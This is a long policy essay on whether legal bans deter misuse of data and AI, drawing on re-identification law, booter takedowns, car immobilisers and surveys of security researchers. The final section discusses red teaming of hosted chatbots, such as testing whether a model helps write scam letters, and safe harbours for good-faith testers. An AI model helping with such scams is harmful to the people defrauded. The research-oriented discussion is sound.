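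The ICO learned about AM only because he threatened his sister in writing, after concealing his discovery from the council for about two months. If he had just stopped speaking to her, the council might never have known.

Misuse of an AI model would be easier to detect than re-identification if the developer runs the model on its own servers. If someone runs an open-weight model at home, the developer knows as little about it as a hospital knows about someone re-identifying its patient data on a laptop.

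### Does the ban work, or is nobody looking?

The shortage of cases could mean that the ban works, that few people try to re-identify anyone, or that the authorities rarely find out. More than one of these may be true.

There is little evidence that the ban explains the low numbers. It may well influence researchers, who have careers to lose and institutions that expect them to obey the law. But known malicious attacks on research data were already extremely rare when Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2017, before the British offence existed, so the ban had hardly any known attacks to reduce. It also didn't stop AM, who removed the redactions about six months after the Act took effect, though he may never have heard of section 171.

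More plausibly, few people attempt statistical re-identification. Matching records can take skill and patience, and criminals have had easier ways to get medical secrets, such as stealing records with names on them. Phillips and colleagues warn that this could change quickly. If hospitals protect their named records better, research files may become the more attractive target.

Rarity is a weaker explanation for cases like AM's. Copying and pasting takes no skill, and faulty redactions are not unusual. Someone who receives a redacted file about himself may also badly want to know whose name is under the black box.

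There is stronger evidence that nobody is looking. No public body monitors the use of de-identified data, and the ICO mostly learns of offences when somebody reports them. Even for section 170, where employers often notice the offence and know who did it, investigators took up fewer than one in ten reports. Re-identification would often go unreported. Detection is so weak that the official figures could be the same whether Britain had five re-identifications a year or five thousand, but this does not prove that there are many hidden offences.

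The ICO could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many section 171 reports it receives, who makes them and what happens to them. If it received hundreds and investigated almost none, enforcement would be at least part of the problem, but if it received a handful, the offence might be rare or well hidden.

Telling those two possibilities apart would require evidence that does not depend on reports. Researchers could run an anonymous survey asking people who work with de-identified data whether they have ever identified someone in it. Criminologists use such surveys for other offences that police rarely hear about. Some people would lie, but a substantial number of admissions would show that the official figures miss most offences.

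A data holder could also add invented patients to a file and create a matching online profile for each, with its own email address. A message to that address mentioning the invented diagnosis would show that someone had matched the two. This test would miss anyone who made the match but sent no message. Holders who let researchers analyse data only on the holder's own computers could search the activity logs for attempts to single out one person. People who know their employer or data provider is watching will probably behave better than people with a copy at home, so the logs would understate the problem elsewhere.

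None of these methods alone would show whether a ban had caused a low rate of re-identification. To find out, researchers would need to run the same survey before and after a new ban, and compare the results with those from a similar country without one. If re-identification fell only where the ban took effect, the ban would be the most likely explanation, but it would explain little if re-identification was rare in both countries throughout. Britain's offence has been in force since 2018, so researchers would have to start in a country that has not yet banned re-identification.

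## Do bans on misuse deter?

Even a ban that nobody enforces may reduce an offence if people are afraid to break it. The standard account of that fear is the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who compare what they stand to gain with what they stand to lose. The loss they expect is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity, so the state can make a crime less attractive by punishing it more often or more heavily.

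### Certainty and severity

Suppose re-identifying a patient carries two years in prison, and the courts convict one offender in 1,000. Each offender then faces an expected punishment of 0.73 days in prison. Doubling the sentence to four years would raise that to 1.46 days. Keeping the sentence at two years but convicting 1 offender in 20 would raise it to 36.5 days, which would take a 100-year sentence at the original conviction rate.

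In this formula, doubling the chance of conviction to 1 in 500 has the same effect as doubling the sentence. The chance of conviction matters more in the example because 1 in 1,000 can be raised many times over, while a prison sentence can't last longer than the offender's life. But convicting 50 times as many offenders would take investigators and money, while a legislature can double a sentence with one vote. If people behaved exactly as the formula assumes, rare but very heavy punishment would be the cheapest way to deter them.

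The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that making long sentences longer has much effect. One likely reason is that people care less about the distant future, so a fourth year in prison frightens them less than the first.

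Severe penalties can also make punishment less certain. Researchers now face mild sanctions, such as losing access to a data set. Phillips and colleagues argue that jumping from these to a felony would be disproportionate, and that the authorities would then apply the law less consistently. They compare this with mandatory minimum sentences, which courts have applied reluctantly and unevenly. In their view, a modest penalty that is certain would deter more than a severe one that is very unlikely.

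Becker's model also assumes that offenders have some idea of how likely they are to be punished. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) reproduces posts from a hackers' forum whose members disagreed widely about the risk. One member put the chance that the police would come for a hacker at 10–20% in the United States and 40–50% in Europe, without giving any evidence. Another wrote, "No one ever gets caught so it doesn't matter." Several advised routing attacks through a country whose companies would not answer foreign police. These people did think about punishment, but they judged the risk from rumours. A government could therefore double its conviction rate without deterring anyone if potential offenders didn't hear about the change.

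The actual odds of being prosecuted for re-identifying data are probably very low. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has prosecuted only about one person for every 175 reports of unlawfully obtaining data, an offence that is much easier to notice.

### A treaty against computer crime

The best evidence on whether bans deter computer misuse comes from denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Like re-identification and much AI misuse, these attacks are cheap, need no physical contact with the victim and are hard to trace.

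Hui and colleagues studied how these attacks changed when countries adopted the Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty whose members must outlaw computer crimes and help each other investigate them. Their data covered attacks on computers in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. By the end of that period, 23 of the countries had ratified the treaty. The researchers compared the number of victims per internet host in each country before and after the treaty applied there, and used the other countries to estimate what would have happened without it. They also adjusted for each country's trend and for measures such as unemployment and the rule of law.

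Attacks fell by at least 11.8% where the treaty applied, and by up to 68.7% in countries that accepted the whole treaty, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017). Twelve of the 23 countries joined with reservations, meaning that they opted out of particular duties, and attacks did not fall in those countries. One reservation, which concerned preserving stored computer data for foreign investigators, was associated with significantly more attacks.

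All of these countries had joined the same treaty prohibiting the conduct, but they differed in how much they would help foreign police find the culprit, which affects how certain punishment is. This suggests that the prohibition had little effect by itself, although countries that accept a treaty in full may also differ from those that don't in ways the researchers could not measure.

The treaty's estimated effect also changed over time. In their appendices, Hui and colleagues estimate that countries under the treaty had about 28% more victims in 2004 than they would have had without it. They found no clear difference in 2005, then about 22% fewer victims in 2006 and 2007, and 34% fewer in 2008. Perhaps cooperation between police forces took time to develop, or attackers took time to hear about it. The member countries also changed from year to year, which could account for part of the pattern.

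The appendices also give separate estimates for the treaty and for domestic laws. In most comparisons, countries with more laws against computer crime had fewer victims. But when the researchers compared only the countries that joined the treaty in 2006 with those that never joined, joining was associated with about 44% fewer victims, while the estimate for domestic laws was too small to distinguish from zero. None of these tables includes arrests, so they cannot show how much police work contributed to either result.

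Some of the attacks moved elsewhere. The study counted victims by country, and HKUST reports that the number rose in countries outside the treaty. Attackers seem to have chosen targets in countries whose governments were less likely to pursue them. A national ban on AI misuse could likewise protect people in one country partly by shifting harm to people in another.

### Court cases, seizures and warnings

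Most people who want to knock a rival off an online game can't organise an attack themselves, so they pay a website called a booter, typically $10 to $20 a month, to do it. Running a booter or buying an attack is illegal in most countries. The law stayed much the same while the police tried one tactic after another, so researchers could compare the tactics.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used attack records from decoy computers. Booters often send small requests to badly configured machines, with the victim's address forged as the return address, and the machines then send much larger replies to the victim. The decoys pose as such machines and record who the victim is. For June 2016 to April 2019, the researchers estimated the expected number of attacks each week from the long-term trend and the season, looked for weeks that fell clearly below it, and matched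 those drops to events in the news.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to a much larger police operation. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating, and in May 2023 American authorities seized 13 more. The researchers compared four sets of attack data. They also hosted the page shown at the seized addresses, so they could count the people who still visited.

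| Event | Kind of action | Change in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | Court case | Down 24% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | Court case, at the same time as other disruptions | Down 40% | 8 weeks |
| Seizure of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | One supplier closed, with arrests | Down 21% | 3 weeks |
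| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | Marketplace closed | Down 30% | 13 weeks |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | 15 addresses seized, three arrests | Down 32% | 10 weeks |
| British search adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Warnings to possible customers | Growth in attacks on the UK stopped | Until a few months after the adverts ended |
| First wave, December 2022 | 49 addresses seized, arrests, decoy sites | Down 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
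| Second wave, May 2023 | 13 addresses seized | No clear change | None |

Publicity about convictions had no consistent effect. The two court cases in the table coincided with falls in attacks, but other well-reported cases did not, and the falls varied widely between countries. After the Mirai sentencing, attacks fell by 47% in Poland but by an insignificant 5% in Russia. Collier and colleagues also cite research suggesting that publicity about a harsh sentence increased sales on online drug markets.

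There is less evidence on arrests of customers. In December 2016 police forces in Europe, Australia and the United States arrested 34 people and interviewed 101 suspects. The arrests came a few weeks after the hacking forum HackForums closed the section where booters advertised, when attacks were already well below their usual level. Any effect of the arrests therefore can't be separated from the effect of the closure.

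Action against suppliers worked better, especially when it affected many of them at once. HackForums closed its booter section after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent. This required no conviction, and attacks stayed down for 13 weeks. Customers had lost the place where they compared services and learned which ones worked. PayPal also had some effect when it closed accounts linked to booters. Only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, although vDOS probably remained profitable.

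The least expensive measure targeted customers. Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters and told them that the attacks were illegal. Attacks had been rising in both Britain and the United States. During the campaign, they levelled off in Britain but rose faster in the United States. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds, but note that similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

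Booter customers commonly believed the attacks were harmless and more or less legal. The adverts contradicted that belief just as newcomers were looking for a service, and probably put some of them off. Collier and colleagues do not think the adverts worked by changing anyone's calculation of risk. If this explanation is right, a ban on misuse can influence people who would rather not be criminals, but only if they hear about it. A law that few people have heard of, such as Britain's re-identification offence, loses most of that benefit. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could show a similar warning when a customer types a suspicious request.

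### How quickly suppliers came back

The takedowns that began in December 2022 show how much the police can achieve by targeting suppliers. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within a day. Their operators put up nearly identical sites at new addresses and announced them on Telegram, and some gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption. All the booters seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days.

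The new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, and 23 booters from the first wave never came back. One operator wrote that the income was "risky and unsustainable". Even so, the number of attacks recovered in about six weeks. Two large booters had survived both waves, and new ones appeared. Together, the two survivors accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported. Vu and colleagues infer that demand persisted and that customers found other services or methods.

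The police may also have caused only part of the six-week fall, because attacks often drop around Christmas. In two of the four data sets, attacks also fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when there were no takedowns.

The operation may have had more effect on attitudes. Around 2018, forum members mostly talked about how incompetent British police were. After the takedowns they talked more about arrest, and fewer claimed that booters were legal. The National Crime Agency encouraged this by setting up fake booters, waiting for people to register and then showing them a warning. It later revealed the tactic, so customers could no longer be sure that any booter was genuine. The Light Blue Touchpaper blog post *Taking Down Booters* (2025) says that the police probably cannot eliminate booters, but that making them a niche service for committed criminals "would be a win".

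Like booters, websites that undress people in photographs sell a harmful service cheaply to customers without technical skill, and they depend on hosting and payment companies. If they respond to police seizures as booters did, the seizures would close some sites and make the rest harder to find, but the police would have to repeat the seizures for as long as people wanted the service.

### A lock in every car

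Stealing a car has long been a crime, yet thefts rose steeply in Europe in the early 1990s. Thieves commonly started cars by joining the ignition wires. In 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring manufacturers to build a safeguard into every new passenger car sold from October 1998. The safeguard was an electronic engine immobiliser, which blocks the car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition.

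In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) measured the effect of immobilisers on car theft, using Dutch records of 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers had fitted immobilisers to different models in different years between 1995 and 1998, so the researchers could compare cars of the same age, in the same calendar year, with and without the device. Simply comparing new cars with old ones would have been misleading, because a car's age affects how likely it is to be stolen. They also allowed for thieves' preference for some models.

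The device cut a car's risk of theft by 72%. Some thieves turned to older cars without it, whose risk rose by an estimated 26%, though that figure is imprecise. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a net reduction of 46%. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), lowers this to 40%. It also calculates that manufacturers had to fit the device to 34 cars, at €50 per car, to prevent one theft, for a total of €1,700.

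At first, thieves had to steal the key or tow the car away. After about ten years, some learned to reprogram the car's electronics and start it without the key. This took preparation and technical knowledge, so it didn't help teenagers who wanted a joyride. Cars built up to ten years after the change still had much lower theft rates than cars built before it.

American evidence is similar. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found that thefts of vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched control group. Many older Hyundai and Kia cars lacked the device. According to Consumer Reports, theft claims for those two makes rose faster than for others from 2021, after people posted videos showing how to steal them. The criminal law protected every make equally, so it can't explain why thieves concentrated on these two.

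The immobiliser study measures how much a safeguard adds to an existing ban, since stealing any of the cars was illegal and only some had an immobiliser. The immobilisers added a great deal for many years, but the study does not show that safeguards can replace bans. Not every safeguard works, either. Collier and colleagues cite a study of aircraft hijackings which found that metal detectors and stronger enforcement both reduced hijackings, while tighter screening of baggage and customers did not.

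An AI safeguard also has a harder job than an immobiliser, because it may have to judge intent or consent, while an immobiliser only has to detect the right key. A car's owner wants the immobiliser to work, whereas somebody who downloads an open-weight model to make fake nudes wants to remove the safeguard. Displacement could last longer too. Thieves had fewer unprotected cars to turn to each year as old ones were scrapped, but people can copy an unprotected model indefinitely, although it may come to look crude beside newer ones.

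The comparison is closer for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because customers cannot remove the protection. The developer can also improve the protection after release. To do the same, car makers had to recall the vehicles they had already sold.

### Insurers, file-sharers and the people who misuse AI

Phillips and colleagues argue that deterrence depends heavily on whom a rule applies to. They contrast two American examples. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 restricts how health insurers and employers use genetic information, and they write that such rules achieve widespread compliance. Copyright law forbids everyone from sharing films and music online without permission, and large numbers of people have ignored it. Phillips and colleagues give no compliance figures for either law, but a difference would be easy to explain. An insurer has an address, assets,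 written records and employees who might report it, while a file-sharer is one of millions and often can't be identified.

University researchers who receive patient data usually sign an agreement not to identify anyone, and Phillips and colleagues doubt that making re-identification a criminal offence would deter them any more than the agreement does. A ban would make the most difference to members of the public who have signed nothing, but the authorities are least likely to find these people. Some of them will also live abroad, where the offence does not apply.

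Jane Yakowitz, who proposed a re-identification offence that would apply to everyone, anticipated this objection. As Phillips and colleagues quote her, she accepted that detection and enforcement "would no doubt be very difficult", but denied that the disincentives would necessarily "have no effect". The experience with booters gives her some support, since the British adverts apparently discouraged newcomers without a single arrest. A curious person with little to gain from identifying a neighbour may likewise need only a small reason to stop. Her reply is a good argument for adding a ban to the protections that data already have, but a much weaker one for replacing those protections with a ban, because the people it failed to deter would then meet no other obstacle.

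Among those who misuse AI, the most similar to the insurers are organisations that deploy a system under their own name, such as banks that score loan applicants or employers that sort CVs. Regulators can find them and demand their records. Rules about use have a good chance of working on these organisations if somebody checks that they comply, since a rejected applicant may never learn that a program was involved.

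Customers of a hosted model fall in between. A swindler who writes his letters with a commercial chatbot leaves behind an account, and perhaps a payment record and a log of his requests. Whether the police can trace him depends on what the company recorded and whether it noticed anything wrong. A ban on misuse therefore works better against these customers if the law also requires the developer to keep records and watch for abuse, which is a safeguard mandate. If the developer can let people use the model without an account and keep no logs, its customers become nearly as anonymous as file-sharers.

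Like a typical booter customer, an office worker who makes a fake nude of a colleague may think of it as a prank and not know it is a crime. His victim may also guess who did it, so he runs a greater risk of being caught than most people who download films illegally. Both a warning and a realistic chance of prosecution could deter him.

The strangers who make such pictures for others on 4chan are much more like the file-sharers. So are people who run altered open-weight models at home and fraudsters in countries that will not extradite them. Their expected punishment is close to the 0.73 days in the example, or below it, and a longer sentence would hardly change that. The police could raise the odds of catching them somewhat by infiltrating the forums, as they did with booters, and could pursue the sites that distribute the altered models. Some of these people would stop if they thought they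 faced a real risk of being caught, but those who are determined to cause harm, or who have nothing a court could take, would probably carry on.

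## Do such bans frighten off the researchers who find the flaws?

Researchers such as Latanya Sweeney, who defeated de-identification and published what they had done, are the main reason the public knows that it often fails. A ban on re-identification applies to them too, and they are much easier to catch than a nosy neighbour because they publish under their own names. If the threat of prosecution makes them stop looking, data holders may not learn that their protection is weak until a criminal defeats it. Australia's government faced this objection in 2016, when it proposed a ban three weeks after three researchers had privately warned it about a flaw in its own data.

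### Thirty years of medical bills

On 1 August 2016, Australia's Department of Health put the medical bills of about one in ten Australians on a public website. The file covered treatment under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, from 1984 to 2014, and subsidised medicines from 2003. It held about 3 billion lines on 2.5 million people, according to *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (2018), a report by the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The department hoped the data would help medical researchers and improve health policy.

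It had taken some care over privacy. It encrypted the ID numbers of patients and doctors, gave each patient's year of birth instead of the date, and merged the states and territories into four regions. It also shifted each patient's dates by up to two weeks and removed rare treatments.

Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague, computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, read the department's description of the encryption and suspected a weakness. They guessed the algorithm and reversed it, which revealed the doctors' ID numbers. Their 2017 paper, *Health Data in an Open World*, says that people had discussed the weakness on Twitter weeks earlier, and that simply giving each doctor a random number would have avoided it.

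On 8 September the team told the Australian Bureau of Statistics, which told the health department the same day. The department took the file down at once, but people had already downloaded it about 1,500 times. The researchers assured the department that they would not publish the decrypted numbers or their method until the government understood the problem.

The department told the public on 29 September. The day before, the attorney-general, George Brandis, had announced that re-identifying government data would become a crime.

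The team also tested whether someone could find patients in the file without breaking any encryption. Teague first searched for herself. The file contained 17,310 women born in the same year as her, 59 of whom had given birth in the same two years as she had. None of the 59 matched on her children's exact birthdays, so she was not in the file, but someone could have found a woman who was by using facts from an ordinary online biography. The researchers then ran 43 searches using details from news stories and web pages about well-known mothers, footballers and politicians. Seven produced a single match. Some of those matches may have been coincidences, but seven is roughly what one would expect from a file covering a tenth of the population. The team told the department in December 2016 and published the results a year later.

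### What the Australian bill would have punished

Brandis introduced the bill on 12 October 2016. It covered information that federal agencies had published as de-identified, as Neilsen (2017) explains in *Privacy Amendment (Re-identification Offence) Bill 2016*, an analysis for members of parliament. The bill made it an offence to re-identify such information intentionally, or to disclose re-identified information to anyone except the agency responsible for it. Each offence carried up to two years in prison or a fine of A$21,600, or instead a civil penalty of up to A$108,000. Anyone who re-identified the data, even by accident, also had to tell the agency as soon as practicable or risk a civil penalty of up to A$36,000.

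Agencies and their contractors were exempt when doing their jobs, and so was anyone acting under an agreement with the agency that had published the data. Other people needed an exemption from the attorney-general, who could grant one if he was satisfied that doing so was in the public interest. The exemption could be for research into cryptology, information security or data analysis, or for any other purpose he thought appropriate. He had to consult the privacy regulator first, but parliament could not overturn his decision. Neilsen points out a possible conflict of interest, because a researcher might need his permission to test data that his own department had published.

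Critics also objected that the bill reversed the burden of proof. A defendant who relied on an exemption had to point to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility that it applied. The prosecution then had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did not. The defendant's burden was lighter than under Britain's section 171, which requires defendants to prove their defence.

More unusually, the offences would apply from 29 September 2016, the day after the announcement, and so would cover anything people did while parliament was still debating the bill. The government argued that Brandis's statement had given everyone clear notice, and that backdating the offences would discourage people from re-identifying data in the meantime. Parliament's human rights committee pointed out that international law prohibits retrospective crimes without exception.

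Backdating could also have exposed honest researchers to prosecution. A government spokesperson had told the media that legitimate research could continue. Culnane and his colleagues took this to mean all legitimate research, but the bill protected independent researchers only if an agency or the attorney-general had approved their work. A researcher who relied on the statement and found a flaw in early October might have been unable to report it without admitting to a crime.

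The bill would have covered much more than large datasets. Neilsen gives the example of someone who receives a government document under freedom of information law and reveals badly hidden text by selecting it with a mouse. The father in the Lambeth case found his sister's name in much the same way.

### Would it have stopped the Melbourne team?

In *Comments on the proposed amendments to the Privacy Act to criminalise re-identification* (2016), the three researchers told a Senate inquiry that they would not have found the flaw if the new rules had been in force. The file would then probably have stayed online.

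The government disagreed. The federal Privacy Act does not cover most Australian universities because they are state bodies, and Brandis said the bill would not apply to their employees' work either. If he was right, the Melbourne team's work would have been legal under the bill.

The researchers knew that most universities were outside the Act, but they were unsure how far this protected individuals. That protection did not seem to extend to staff at the Australian National University, which is a federal institution. It was unclear whether it covered students, or university employees who investigated something on their own initiative. Freelance researchers plainly needed an exemption. Such a law could put off even people it does not cover, because they may not want to risk two years in prison on their own reading of a definition.

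The three published their full report on the patients while the bill was before the Senate. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) describes how they later re-identified people in public transport data released by the state of Victoria. So the threat of a ban did not silence three established academics with a university behind them. A student or freelancer who noticed a similar flaw might have kept quiet, and nobody would have known.

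The team wanted parliament to ban harmful uses of the data instead of re-identification. Suppose a bank uses the published medical file to work out which of its customers are dying, and cuts off their credit. It could remove the names from its customer list, match the list to the medical file, mark each entry with a credit decision and then put the names back. The bank would never have matched a name to a medical record, so the bill might not have applied. But the bill might well have applied to a man who asks his wife to search for his record because he fears his employer could find it. A ban on harmful uses would cover the bank but not the couple. It would not be much easier to enforce, because customers would know only that the bank had refused them credit, but it would not threaten people who test the data.

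### How the bill failed

The Australian Senate inquiry received 15 submissions, most of which raised concerns. In its report, the committee called the bill "a necessary and proportionate response" and recommended passing it. The committee accepted that most universities were exempt, and relied on a promise from the Attorney-General's Department to consult the public about who else should be exempt.

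An equal number of senators, from the Australian Labor Party and the Australian Greens, dissented and recommended rejecting the bill. They wrote that it took "a punitive approach towards information security researchers", while agencies that published badly protected data faced no criminal penalty.

The privacy commissioner, Timothy Pilgrim, thought the offences might deter some deliberate re-identification but probably wouldn't remove the risk by themselves. He wanted agencies to improve their own practice first, as iTnews reported in *OAIC tells govt to fix its privacy before criminalising data re-identification*. He proposed a privacy code for the whole public service, with regular audits and staff training. He also suggested a public register of de-identified datasets, partly because it was unclear how prosecutors would prove that an agency had published a dataset as de-identified.

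The Attorney-General's Department denied trying to protect careless agencies. Privacy law already required them to take reasonable steps to protect personal information, and a new procedure made them hire one expert to design the de-identification of sensitive records and another to test it. The department also said that researchers who re-identified someone by accident would not commit the main offence, and that anyone could still say publicly that a dataset was vulnerable.

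That last assurance would have let researchers publish a warning but not prove it by identifying someone, which Culnane and his colleagues argued is the simplest and most convincing way to show that the protection has failed. In 2018 the OAIC found that the health department had broken privacy law by disclosing doctors' information and by preparing the file inadequately. But even after seeing real matches, the regulator was not persuaded that identifying patients was easy enough for the file to count as personal information about them. It would probably have given less weight to a theoretical warning.

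The bill then stalled. The Attorney-General's Department (2017) told senators that debate would resume "when the Government's legislative priorities permit". A year later, Computerworld's *Government hasn't given up on 're-identification' bill* (2018) reported that the government was considering amendments. The bill lapsed in 2019. Sadler's *Govt has another go at criminalising data re-identification* reports that a later review of the Privacy Act proposed bringing it back with changes to meet the committee's concerns. Teague compared jailing data scientists for re-identifying data to banning Geiger counters downwind of Chernobyl.

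### Britain's defence for testers

British researchers had similar worries about section 171. Before it became law, the privacy researcher Olejnik asked in *Reidentification ban is not a solution* who would risk an unlimited fine to do this kind of research. He also predicted that companies would invest less in protecting data if they could rely on the law to punish anyone who broke the protection.

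Section 172 of the Data Protection Act 2018 answers the first of these objections, at least in part. People who re-identify data have a defence if they:

- acted in order to test how well the de-identification worked;
- did not intend to cause, or threaten to cause, anyone damage or distress;
- reasonably believed that the re-identification was justified in the public interest;
- told the Information Commissioner, or a controller responsible for de-identifying the data, without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the re-identification.

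Unlike the Australian bill, section 172 does not require researchers to get permission in advance or work for a particular kind of institution, so an amateur can use the defence on the same terms as a professor.

The Melbourne team would probably have met the first three conditions. They were testing the department's encryption and promised to keep their method private while the government dealt with the problem. They also had good reason to think that finding a flaw in millions of people's medical records would benefit the public.

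It is less certain that the team met the reporting condition. They told the statistics bureau, which was neither the privacy regulator nor the department that published the file. The bureau passed on the warning the same day, and the department told the regulator the next day, so the notice achieved its purpose. A British court might accept a warning that arrived through another agency, but section 172 requires "the person" who re-identified the data to have notified the right body. The team may also have missed the 72-hour limit. They say they decrypted the numbers in September and gave the warning on the 8th, so they could have waited up to a week to report. The words "where feasible" might excuse a short delay.

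The 72-hour deadline suits a single discovery, such as a broken code, better than months of statistical work. One of the team's searches for a footballer produced a single match, but the record might have belonged to a stranger with similar injuries. Researchers need time to work out how likely a mistake is, and section 172 does not specify how confident they must be before the clock starts. The safest course is to report every plausible match immediately, even though some may be wrong.

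Section 172 does solve a problem that the Melbourne team raised with the Senate. Some departments have no way to receive such warnings, and others react badly to being told of their mistakes. A British tester who expects a hostile response from a hospital can go to the Information Commissioner instead. But the defence only helps a person who faces a charge, so it does not prevent an investigation. The tester also has to prove that all the conditions were met, so good records of the purpose of the test and the time of each discovery would be useful.

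### How many researchers change their plans?

The Melbourne team predicted a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful and useful work because they fear legal trouble. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from people who look for security flaws in software and devices, who face similar risks under hacking, copyright and contract law.

Three surveys have asked researchers about this. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* came from a working group that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) convened in 2015. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) invited people who had posted to security mailing lists to take part. *Under Pressure* (Dissent Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed security researchers and journalists.

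| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 414 researchers in 51 countries | 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them working with a company to disclose a flaw | Volunteers, probably with more experience of disclosure than most |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 of 1,369 people invited | 49% had feared legal action; 22% had received a threat; over 38% had avoided studying something because of legal concerns | Only 8% of those invited completed the survey |
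| Dissent Doe and Whittaker | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | 52% of the researchers had received a legal threat; 44% of all respondents said fear of threats had affected their work | Volunteers; the 44% includes fear of threats from criminals |

These percentages may be too high, because people who have received a threat have more reason to answer a survey about threats. They could also be too low, because researchers who left the field out of fear would not have been on recent mailing lists and would have been less likely to see the invitation.

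Fear of legal action did not always change what researchers did. In the NTIA survey, 92% of researchers generally coordinated with the company or a third party before disclosing a flaw, and the working group concluded that this fear was "not a barrier per se". In Dissent Doe and Whittaker's survey, 63% of those who had received legal threats did not retract or change their work, but that figure leaves out projects that fear kept people from starting. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that about half of those who had feared legal action had changed or abandoned a project because of it, and one respondent had kept quiet about a flaw for a decade.

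*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) observes that many academics do not consider legal risk, or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. A new offence would not discourage researchers who have never heard of it, but they could still be prosecuted for it.

Interviews give a better idea of the damage when researchers do hold back. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) summarises interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain, and *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) reports them in full. Some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas of research. Others had found security flaws and kept them secret. A stranger offered one of them a life-changing sum to hand over a collection of these flaws and keep quiet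 about it. The researcher refused, but the offer shows that an unreported flaw can endanger the public even when the person who found it is honest.

None of the three surveys measured the effect of a ban on re-identification. Counting published attacks on British datasets before and after 2018 would give some idea, although a fall might only mean that British data holders were publishing less data.

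### Asking permission, and breaking digital locks

Researchers could avoid most of the legal risk by getting the company's consent. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested this by having four security experts ask 75 technology companies for permission to examine a product. They left out companies that might not have received the request and those they had stopped corresponding with, usually because the company wanted a phone call. Of the remaining 53, 15 agreed. The two academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, while the two independent researchers got it from 2 of 20.

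Companies also attached conditions to their consent. Four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. Schneier's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the lawyer Kendra Albert's argument that such agreements silence researchers while leaving companies free not to fix the flaws. Even asking for consent seemed risky to some. Three experts who had been willing to take part in the study withdrew, and fear of retaliation by companies was one of the reasons.

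In the United States, researchers who go ahead without consent may violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Congress passed it in 1998, partly to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films and music. But software is also under copyright, and many products have a lock that prevents users from inspecting the program. A researcher who gets past the lock to look for flaws may therefore violate the law without giving anyone a copy. The copyright holder can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the work. In the best-known case, researchers at Princeton withdrew a paper that a conference had accepted.

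The law lets the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. Security researchers asked for one. Software companies opposed it, and their trade group, the Business Software Alliance, argued that the researchers had offered very little evidence that anyone was giving up good-faith testing because of the law. The researchers still won a limited exemption. Pisaniello and colleagues describe it as important progress, but people they interviewed said it did not always remove their worries. The interviewees were also unsure whether recent improvements more broadly would last, because many depend on informal decisions or non-binding guidance.

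A private company can use this American law against researchers who have embarrassed it, and a threatening letter may be enough to deter them. To prosecute under section 171, Britain's re-identification ban, a company would need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. British researchers therefore have less reason to fear that an angry company will use the offence against them, although it could still complain to the regulator or bring a civil claim.

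### Testing AI on the developer's terms

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a chatbot will help a swindler write convincing letters to pensioners. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the researcher usually has to open an account and accept terms of service that forbid trying to get round the safeguards, even though the test requires it. The developer can then end the research by closing the account, with no need for a criminal law, prosecutor or court. A researcher who opens another account under a false name, as a real swindler could, may risk an accusation of fraud.

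The people Pisaniello and colleagues interviewed named contract law as a source of legal risk more often than any other area of law, including the laws against hacking. So even if a government punished only the misuse of AI and wrote a generous exception for research, outsiders might still be afraid to test the models.

As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers make two promises to people who test models in good faith, including by red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue them, and under a technical one, it would not suspend their accounts for the testing. The second promise matters because researchers can't finish a study without access to the model, even if nobody sues them.

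A developer would need a way to tell researchers from swindlers posing as researchers. It could ask researchers to register before they start, but then it would be choosing its own critics, and the companies in Gamero-Garrido's study trusted academics much more readily than independent researchers. It could instead judge people afterwards by what they did, as section 172 does. Someone who reported a weakness promptly and harmed nobody would get their account back. That would be fairer to independent researchers, although they would have to start work without knowing whether the company would accept their explanation.

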